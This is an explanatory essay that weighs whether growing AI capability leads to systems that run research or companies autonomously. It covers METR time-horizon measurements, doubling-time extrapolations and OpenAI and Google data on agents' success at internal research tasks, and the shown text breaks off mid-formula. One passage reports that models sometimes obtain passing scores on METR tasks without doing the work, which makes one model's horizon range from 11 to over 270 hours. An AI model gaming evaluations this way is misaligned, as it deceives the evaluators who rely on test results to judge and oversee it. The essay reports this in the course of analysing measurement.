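# Whether continued growth in AI capability leads to systems that run research or companies on their own

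## Stating the claim so that it can be judged

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT first reached the public as programs that answered questions in text. Developers now also sell them as *agents*, which are models that use a browser, a code editor or other software to work through an assignment in many steps before reporting back. The assignments that agents can finish have become longer. According to OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), AI systems could at first do software tasks that take a person a few seconds, and could later do tasks that take more than an hour. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, expected them to do tasks that take days or weeks soon. It added that it did not know how to think about systems that could do work that would take a person centuries.

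Some people infer from this lengthening that anyone will soon be able to give a system a goal such as "discover new physics" or "run this company" and leave it alone. Others think the inference fails, but disagree about where. OpenAI describes two schools of thought. One regards AI as a "normal technology" that spreads as the printing press and the internet did, giving people and institutions time to adapt. The other expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to develop and spread at unprecedented speed.

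The debate is hard to follow partly because people have different events in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of forecasts that people had revised that autumn, has a section headed "Time Until What?". A forecast about long programming tasks and a forecast about companies without managers can both be called forecasts of "AI progress", but evidence for one may give little support to the other.

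### The terms

A *well-specified task*, such as "Stop the tap dripping", has a goal fixed in advance, and a person or, often, a machine can quickly check whether the work succeeded. An *open-ended goal* leaves the system to choose the problems, the methods and when to stop, and its success may show only much later. If the goal is "Make this house a good one to grow old in", nobody will know for twenty years whether the builder succeeded.

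A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a new bookkeeper gets about half of her jobs right when they would take an experienced colleague an hour, her 50% time horizon is one hour. Software that did the same jobs equally well in four minutes would also have a one-hour horizon, because the measure uses the colleague's time. The bookkeeper's 80% horizon is shorter, perhaps ten minutes, because she makes fewer mistakes on shorter jobs. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series of these measurements.

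*Doubling time* is how long a measured quantity takes to double. Savings that earn 7% a year have a doubling time of about ten years. *Reliability* is the share of attempts that succeed on tasks of a given length and kind. A courier may deliver 98 of 100 parcels correctly in his own town but 80 of 100 in a city he does not know, so a reliability figure means little unless it specifies the kind of task.

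A system *runs autonomously* if it pursues a goal for months without people planning or correcting its work. People may still own the system, set limits and do physical work. For example, a restaurant owner might go abroad for the season and leave the manager a budget and a ban on borrowing. The manager picks the menu, hires the cooks and stops serving lunch if it loses money. If the owner calls every evening with changes, the manager is not running the restaurant autonomously. An agent that works all night on an assignment does not qualify either.

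### The argument in six premises

1. Measured capability has grown at a steady or rising rate.
2. The growth continues.
3. Skill on well-specified tasks carries over to open-ended goals.
4. The systems are reliable, cheap and permitted enough for organisations to use them in this way.
5. So the systems run research or companies autonomously.
6. So society changes in kind.

Strictly speaking, premises 5 and 6 are conclusions, but they belong in the list because neither follows from the lines above it without further assumptions. Premise 5 follows only if the growth goes far enough, and an ability can double every few months for years without reaching the required level. Premise 6 follows only if such systems spread beyond a few showcase examples and no slower step limits the result.

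Premise 1 is the easiest to support. Researchers run each new system on the same benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and plot the results. Clark's essay *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) collects many such results. Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws, so he relies on the trend across all of them. This addresses flaws that differ from test to test, but not a flaw that the tests share. Because a benchmark needs a scoring rule, its designers tend to pick tasks with clear right answers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried work, and averaging results across benchmarks does not remove it.

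Past measurements alone cannot establish premise 2. The relevant evidence concerns what drives the growth: spending, chips, energy, data and research effort. *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, Clark's 2026 lecture at Oxford, states that it assumes continued progress, because performance has risen fairly predictably with computing power and data, and companies are already putting hundreds of billions of dollars into computing facilities. Companies can also choose to slow down. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive wants limits on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence, and that his company paused training of its most capable models in September. Premise 2 is therefore partly a prediction about what companies and governments will decide.

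"Capability" means test performance in the first two premises and something much wider in the fifth, and only premise 3 connects the two meanings. Further high test scores add little support for that connection. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the neutral set-up, and 99.9% with software support that rival developers could not use. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation that runs the test declined to treat even the higher score as proof of general intelligence, because closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

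Better evidence comes from watching the same systems do tidy and untidy work inside an organisation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. In both cases, a researcher had already chosen and assigned the tasks. If skill varies this much between related assignments in one laboratory, we need separate evidence that it transfers to goals for which nobody has assigned tasks.

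Premise 4 combines three conditions: reliability, price and permission. A system can meet two and fail the third. The evidence for reliability is error rates and the damage from errors that nobody catches. The evidence for price is the total bill, including the hours people spend on checking. Permission depends on law, insurance, contracts and the willingness of staff and customers. Altman himself expects permission to lag. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), he said that people trust other people more than they trust an AI, even where that is irrational, and that patients may want the human doctor even when the AI doctor is better.

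A single firm or research programme would be enough to show that premise 5 is possible if complete records covering months of its work contained no human planning or correction. The records matter because outsiders cannot see private guidance, such as phone calls. The evidence for premise 6 comes from economic statistics and the history of earlier technologies. Both kinds of evidence accumulate slowly, and the statistics can only confirm a change after it has begun.

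### Where the disputed step lies

*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai et al., 2026) describes three levels of AI system. A chatbot answers questions. An autonomous agent uses tools and operates software to complete long tasks from end to end. At the highest level, organisational autonomy, a group of agents sets strategic direction, makes business decisions under uncertainty, coordinates work across roles and keeps the organisation in business and profitable. Research has similar levels. A system can answer a question about physics, carry out an analysis that a physicist has specified, or decide which question to spend the next five years on.

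Few people dispute that AI systems have progressed from chatbots to agents, and time horizons measure how far they have come as agents. People disagree about whether an agent that can handle long enough tasks can therefore run an organisation. Zeng and colleagues see a real gap between the two. In much of coding and mathematics, tests or known answers show whether the work is correct. But a business decision rarely has one right answer that anyone can verify in advance, and its results depend on customers and competitors and may take months or years to appear.

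That makes such decisions hard to train for as well as hard to grade. A firm's records show what it decided and what followed, but not how the alternatives would have turned out. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, Google and several universities, therefore built a simulated e-commerce company and market in which agents can replay the same situation with different decisions. Their agents kept experimenting with advertising despite weak early returns, but they had explicit long-term strategic guidance. An organisation on the top rung would have to produce that guidance itself.

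Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, offers a possible way round the gap. He argues that progress in fields with checkable answers will extend to AI research, and that automated AI research will lead to systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Premise 3 would then have to hold at first only for AI research, and success there would support premise 2, since the systems would be helping to continue their own growth. Clark gives a reason to think AI research is suited to automation. He does not think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he says the field advances mostly by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is persuasive for the engineering but less so for the choice of what to try, and Clark cites the need for creativity as his reason for not expecting full automation sooner.

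### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

A change "in kind" has to mean something more specific than a very large change. Electricity transformed most of what people do, yet the Knight First Amendment Institute's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, counts it as normal. The most important candidate for a change in kind is that the work no longer needs a person in the loop.

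Suppose a firm's staff can spend 4,000 hours a week steering and checking machine work, and every ten hours of that work require one hour of their attention. The firm can then use at most 40,000 hours of machine work a week, however many computers it buys. In general, the limit is *H*/*a*, where *H* is the hours of attention available and *a* is the hours of attention that each hour of machine work requires. Better systems lower *a* and raise the limit, but as long as *a* is above zero, the limit still depends on the number of staff. If *a* reaches zero, the supply of computers sets the limit instead.

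In practice the boundary is blurred, because the ceiling becomes very high well before *a* reaches zero. Clark expects organisations with 10,000 synthetic workers for each human. Much therefore depends on whether *a* has a floor above zero. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan expects that it does. He thinks AI can do anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential.

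The ability to copy a worker would be another break with the past. A good factory manager takes decades to train and can run one factory. If software could do the job, each additional manager would require only the computing power to run it, though all the copies would share the same blind spots. Computing power would then become the scarce input. Employers now compete for skilled people, but Clark expects a growing part of the economy to spend on computing instead. He also expects new bottlenecks where fast digital work depends on slower physical work, as in drug trials. A person could accept premises 1 to 5 and still doubt premise 6 because of these bottlenecks.

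### Who holds the argument, and who denies which premise

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Conversations with Tyler that an AI will clearly someday run the whole of OpenAI much better than he does. He sometimes moves from the pace of progress to its consequences without giving the steps between them. For example, Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports him inferring, from one year of acceleration and another that he expects, that people's expectations of AI will have "totally changed". He does not present full automation as his aim, as the TechRadar headline *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* shows.

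Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described AI systems that take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, as a capable employee would. He expected them to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites that kind of prediction as technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck. The label fits Amodei's forecast better than it fits the rest of his essay, which discusses experiments that no amount of intelligence can speed up.

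Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the fullest case from public evidence. He argues that AI systems can do much of AI research, then adds that the same evidence points to a growing ability to run businesses. This second claim is premise 3, and he gives it no separate support. In his Oxford lecture, he shifts the burden of proof to his listeners by asking them to tell him "how the world stays normal".

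Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists known for the "normal technology" view, deny premise 5 and the speed that premise 4 requires. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable, and with Bommasani they call advanced AI transformative. They expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. Narayanan distinguishes delegating a task from automating it, and automating a task from automating a whole process. He cites software engineering as a precedent, since AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies that still need engineers. He does not base his objection on AI agents' present weaknesses in creativity and judgement, because developers may soon overcome them. However, one precedent is weak support for a rule about all cognitive work.

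Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, denies premise 3 before any question of open-ended goals arises. He argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate what agents do in real research work. He also denies premise 2 for that work, where he finds much slower growth than the benchmark trend implies. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) extends his scepticism to the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself.

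Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks do well on cases resembling their training data and fail unpredictably on others. This contradicts premise 3, since an open-ended goal keeps producing unfamiliar cases. He also doubts that more data and computing will fix the problem, which puts premise 2 in question. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, denies premise 2 for language models. He thinks that systems trained mainly on text lack the model of the physical world that planning requires. As an example, he said in 2022 that no text-trained model would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but within a year GPT-4 could answer that question correctly. His wider claim about planning does not depend on this example, and the whole argument could still be made about a different kind of system.

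## Extending a capability trend: the calculation and its assumptions

People who expect AI capability to keep growing usually cite METR's chart, which plots the time horizon of each leading AI model against the model's release date. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, which can be extended to tasks that take a person a month or a year. How far to trust that extension depends on how METR calculates each point and on what has made time horizons grow.

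### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. METR still uses the method and describes it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page it updates as it tests new models.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR then runs the model six times on every task and uses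 software to score the attempts.

A model usually succeeds on short tasks and fails on long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to its success rate. If *t* is the time that a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Only the ratio *t*/*h* matters, which means that going from one hour to two counts for as much as going from ten to twenty. Finally, METR plots the logarithm of *h* against release date and fits a straight line through successive models. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

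Task length works as a measure of difficulty because the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model succeeds at it, according to METR's summary of the paper, also called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single one.

But a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. If the model made random slips at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but it was less than a tenth. The model must therefore fail some short tasks while completing some long ones. METR describes a similar pattern for GPT-5, which solved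 about a third of the tasks close to its horizon every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, so it does not show how long an AI can work unattended. Combining small tasks does not make a longer one either. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The human times are also for people who are new to the project. METR advises reading "two hours" as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and an experienced employee who knows the code might need much less time for the same work.

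### Doubling times since 2019

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of the series in round numbers. METR added the last model in May 2026 and noted that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (the first ChatGPT) | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
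| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The doubling time of this series depends on the period measured. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019. By August 2025 it had shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since the start of 2024, using Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks it adopted in January 2026.

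The newest estimate dates from 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented results from new tasks, called TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tasks include far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities still grew exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. Press reports put the new doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is longer than the earlier estimate of 89 days, but it does not show that progress slowed, because METR had changed the tasks and, in March, had corrected an error that inflated the values of recent models.

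The table allows a rough check. The time horizon rises from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Mythos Preview, a 240-fold increase, or 7.9 doublings. The models are about three years apart, so the horizon doubled about every four and a half months on average, or faster if Mythos Preview's true horizon is above 16 hours.

### Working out a date

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it equals the present horizon multiplied by 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting this equal to a target and solving for *t* gives

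*t* = *d* × log₂(target / present)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, and multiplying it by *d* converts it into months. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Going from 16 hours to a working month takes 3.4 doublings, and going from 16 hours to a working year takes 7.0.

A system with a 50% success rate fails half the time, so the same calculation is also useful at 80%. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, which is 5.4 doublings from a one-month horizon and 9.0 from a one-year horizon. METR has found very similar trends at the two success rates, so the same doubling times can be used for both.

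| Doubling time | Months to a working month, at 50% | Months to a working year, at 50% | Months to a working month, at 80% | Months to a working year, at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 | 20 | 16 | 26 |
| 3.6 months | 12 | 25 | 19 | 32 |
| 7 months | 24 | 49 | 38 | 63 |

The projection starts in spring 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with 50% success doubles every 89 days, it would reach one working year around the end of 2027. It would reach that length in 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and in 2030 if it doubles every seven months. At 80% success and a seven-month doubling time, the date would be 2031.

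An error in the doubling time, *d*, matters more than an error in the starting value, because doubling *d* doubles the wait, while doubling the present horizon shortens it by only one doubling time. The doubling time is also the more robust of the two estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, a shift of that size would change the wait by about four months.

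METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger testers, a bias the reanalysis could not rule out. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the chart shows.

A later starting point gives similar dates. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best models available in November 2026 can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's index of benchmark results and did not measure it directly. Starting from 35 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach tasks of a working month in eight months and tasks of a working year in 21 months, in the second half of 2028.

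### Why the newest values are the least certain

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026, it was running short of tasks that were too hard for the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, growing from the low end of that interval to the high end would take about 13 months. Lee reports that David Rein of METR warned readers on Twitter to take the description of the measurement as extremely noisy literally.

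Long tasks are expensive to write and even more expensive to time, since someone has to pay a professional to spend days on each. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, twice as many as in the previous version. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, calls such times "guesstimated" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she expected the leading horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 led her to think that forecast was much too low, although she did not take its measured horizon of 12 hours literally.

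With so few hard tasks left, small decisions in the analysis matter more. METR (2026) describes an error in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. On its own, a 20% reduction delays the extrapolated date by little more than a month.

METR's human completion times also have weaknesses. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they come from a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers. METR also averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for those failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A larger and more typical group of testers would probably be slower, which would also make the models look better.

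Estimates differ most because of how cheating is scored. Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, and METR uses both software and human reviewers to look for such attempts. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's 50% horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. Starting from 11 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working month in 14 months, whereas a horizon of over 270 hours already exceeds it. Fitting the curve more precisely can't resolve this difference, because the disagreement is about what counts as success.

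In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus suggests a partial remedy, which is to measure at a success rate of 80% or 95%. Mythos Preview exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% level, so there is still plenty of room to measure progress at the higher rates. He also thinks 50% is too low for judging whether anyone can rely on a system. He is right about reliability, but higher success rates are harder to measure. METR says that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

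### A second yardstick

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, without using how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability by finding the values that best reproduce the known results. This lets Epoch compare models that took different tests and add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixed the scale partly by setting the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

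Epoch estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam mentions a rule of thumb for comparing these figures with METR's. Among models on METR's chart, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By this rule, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year is one every 3.7 months.

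This agrees well with METR's results, but it is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be, because the five-point rule used in the conversion comes from METR's own data. The benchmarks in the index also tend to resemble METR's tasks in having checkable answers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that even the two models at the top of the index fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

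Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports two apparently conflicting results for Mythos Preview. Outside estimates put the model on the ECI's existing trend, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed six months of progress in two months. Todd guessed that Anthropic's index contained more programming and agent tasks. A reader then pointed out that the outside estimate had been converted from Anthropic's numbers, so the two results were not independent.

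Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to both yardsticks, which is that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability. On such a scale, one unit would always represent the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius does for temperature. METR's chart gives equal space to the step from one hour to two and the step from one month to two, but the two steps may not be equally hard. A straight line on the chart shows exponential growth in task length, measured by human working time, and does not establish that capability itself is growing exponentially.

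### Exponential, faster than exponential, or levelling off

METR fits an exponential because it matched the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowing. This second reason is less convincing. As METR notes, small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling, so the early data cannot rule one out.

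Horizons could be approaching a ceiling without current measurements showing it. Suppose that no model built by present methods can exceed a horizon of 1,000 hours, and that horizons approach this limit along a logistic curve. At 16 hours, the curve lies less than 2% below a pure exponential. METR could not detect a gap that small, since its interval for one model runs from 5 to 66 hours. With an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would still reach a working month after 13 months, compared with 12 on the exponential, but it would never reach a working year.

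A faster-than-exponential curve is just as hard to distinguish from an exponential early on. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. The horizon then reaches a working month after 11 months and a working year after 19, compared with 25 months for a working year on the exponential. The doubling times (3.6, 3.24, 2.92 months and so on) add up to 36 months, when the formula gives an infinite horizon. All three curves reach a working month within about two months of each other and diverge clearly only after that.

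Todd gives the main argument for the faster curve. A model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months, so later doublings should require less new ability than earlier ones. A reader of his essay replied that people do not develop this way, because a junior programmer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks cannot automatically guide a large project for years. The reader seems to me to describe human skill better, but it remains open how fast a model could learn in training what a senior programmer learns over years.

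Results so far have not settled whether growth is faster than exponential. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, used a faster-than-exponential curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours at the end of that year. When GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes in August, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called this strong evidence against the curve. That seemed fair at the time, but Mythos Preview reached four hours the following spring, only a few months behind the scenario. One model could still be a fluke. Todd also thinks an unusually large training run is a likely explanation, since Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model.

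The shape of a capability curve can depend on the measure used. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* concludes that faster-than-exponential growth has little support so far on METR's measure, but more on a measure that compares models' reliability with people's. On the second measure, a model that matched people at every task length would have an unlimited horizon, even though people often fail at long tasks. That curve therefore has to rise steeply as models approach human reliability.

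Anthropic's index shows the same difficulty with newer data. METR found that it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace, but Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that scores from unreleased models rule this out. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fits quite well. A jump brings all later forecast dates forward by the same amount, while faster growth brings more distant dates forward by more, so the gap between forecasts using 1.63 and 1.9 would widen with each year of extrapolation.

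### What feeds the trend, and what could slow it

Since the data don't show which curve is right, the case for any of them has to rest on what causes the growth. Developers have trained successive models with more computing power, which they pay for from investment and sales. Researchers have also found algorithms that get more ability out of the same computing power. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Marcus credits much of the recent advance to the tools around the model, such as code interpreters and programs that check its work.

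Reinforcement learning is the most likely reason for the faster pace since 2024. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of capability, all of which mainly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Another test, in which models had no external tools, showed no acceleration, although Epoch had too little early data to be sure. The faster trend may therefore not extend to work that is harder to check.

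Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects appreciable slowing from 2027. One reason to expect this is that developers could at first expand reinforcement learning with little extra computing power. If it takes up 1% of the computing power in a training run, multiplying it by ten adds only 9% to the total. Once it takes up half, a tenfold increase makes the run 5.5 times as large. On this view, reinforcement learning gave the trend a one-time boost that moved it forward by less than a year, and the doubling time will drift back towards seven months.

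The other reason is cost. A five-gigawatt computing site would cost about $200 billion, with $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power. Another fivefold increase would bring the total to $1 trillion. The growth of training may slow around 2030 because of limits that Epoch AI has examined: the supply of electricity, chips and training data, and delays in moving data between chips.

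Those who expect the trend to hold can point to revenue. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, so customers are paying for a growing part of the expansion. But companies can't buy chips that haven't been made, and Todd also warns about supply. The price of computing power had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months.

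For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff looked for signs of slowing in Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae reports that they saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR is not confident in this conclusion, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The 12 months also cover only the beginning of the period in which Ord expects a slowdown, and they end before the limits around 2030.

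How much a limit on computing power would slow the trend depends on how much of the trend computing power explains. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI in research, and is sure that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, a limit on spending would slow the trend more than METR's explanation implies.

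Suppose that growth in computing power and better algorithms each contribute half of the present trend, which has a doubling time of 3.6 months. If computing power grows half as fast, the trend slows to three quarters of its present speed, the doubling time becomes 4.8 months, and the trend reaches a working year in 33 months instead of 25. If computing power stops growing altogether, the doubling time becomes 7.2 months and the trend reaches a working year in 50 months, in the middle of 2030. The delay would probably be longer still, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a shortage of it would also slow progress in algorithms.

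## Converting benchmark scores into work done in real organisations

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a way to score the result, whereas assignments at work often lack much of the background. The result at work also has to fit existing code, data and colleagues. *External validity* is how far a test result holds under such conditions. The direct way to measure it is to count how often agents succeed at tasks that people gave them in their jobs. OpenAI and Google published such counts in autumn 2026 for AI research inside their own companies.

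### Success rates at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI released its data in two rounds and counted success differently in each. In September, it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. A task counted as a success even if a researcher had intervened, and researchers had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

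The November figures count only tasks that agents finished on their own. OpenAI estimates that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Success also varies widely with the kind of work. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, while the other rows are narrower kinds of task.

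| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The tasks in the upper half of the table mostly require an agent to read something and report on it, while those in the lower half require it to make or start something that works with everything around it. For example, inference code, which runs a finished model for its users, has to suit the model, the chips and the traffic at once.

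Because success rates differ so much between kinds of task, the overall rate depends on what researchers choose to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed during the year, so researchers choosing better tasks to delegate may explain part of the rise. Suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference-code tasks. If researchers assign equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 52%. If they assign three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it rises to 65.5%, although the agents have not improved. Sorting tasks by length does not remove this effect, since either kind can take three hours.

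A change in the mix of work could also hide some of the improvement, because researchers who come to trust their agents may hand over harder work. In any case, a change of mix is unlikely to account for the whole rise. The 23% rate for March is below the lowest rate in the table, so the spring mix would have to have been extremely unfavourable for the autumn agents to produce the same rate on it.

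An agent that fails more than half the time can still save time if its work is quick to check. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and checking the result takes *c* hours, delegation saves *pt* − *c* hours on average. At a 46% success rate, delegating a three-hour task saves time if checking takes less than about 1 hour 23 minutes. Checking is not always that quick. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. Estimating the time saved therefore requires the checking time as well as the success rate.

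Google released similar data in October with its model Gemini 4 Argon. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes Google's chart as very similar to OpenAI's, except that it covers a single period and so cannot show growth. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Anthropic's main published measure is the share of its research work that Claude leads under human supervision. The Rundown AI points out that this is different from the success rate on delegated tasks.

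### How success falls with length

Organisations usually need more than a 50% chance of success, so it matters how quickly the time horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes the simplest model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would take to do the task. In this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human eight hours has a 25% chance of completing one that takes sixteen, because it has to get through two eight-hour stretches in a row.

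If *T* is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

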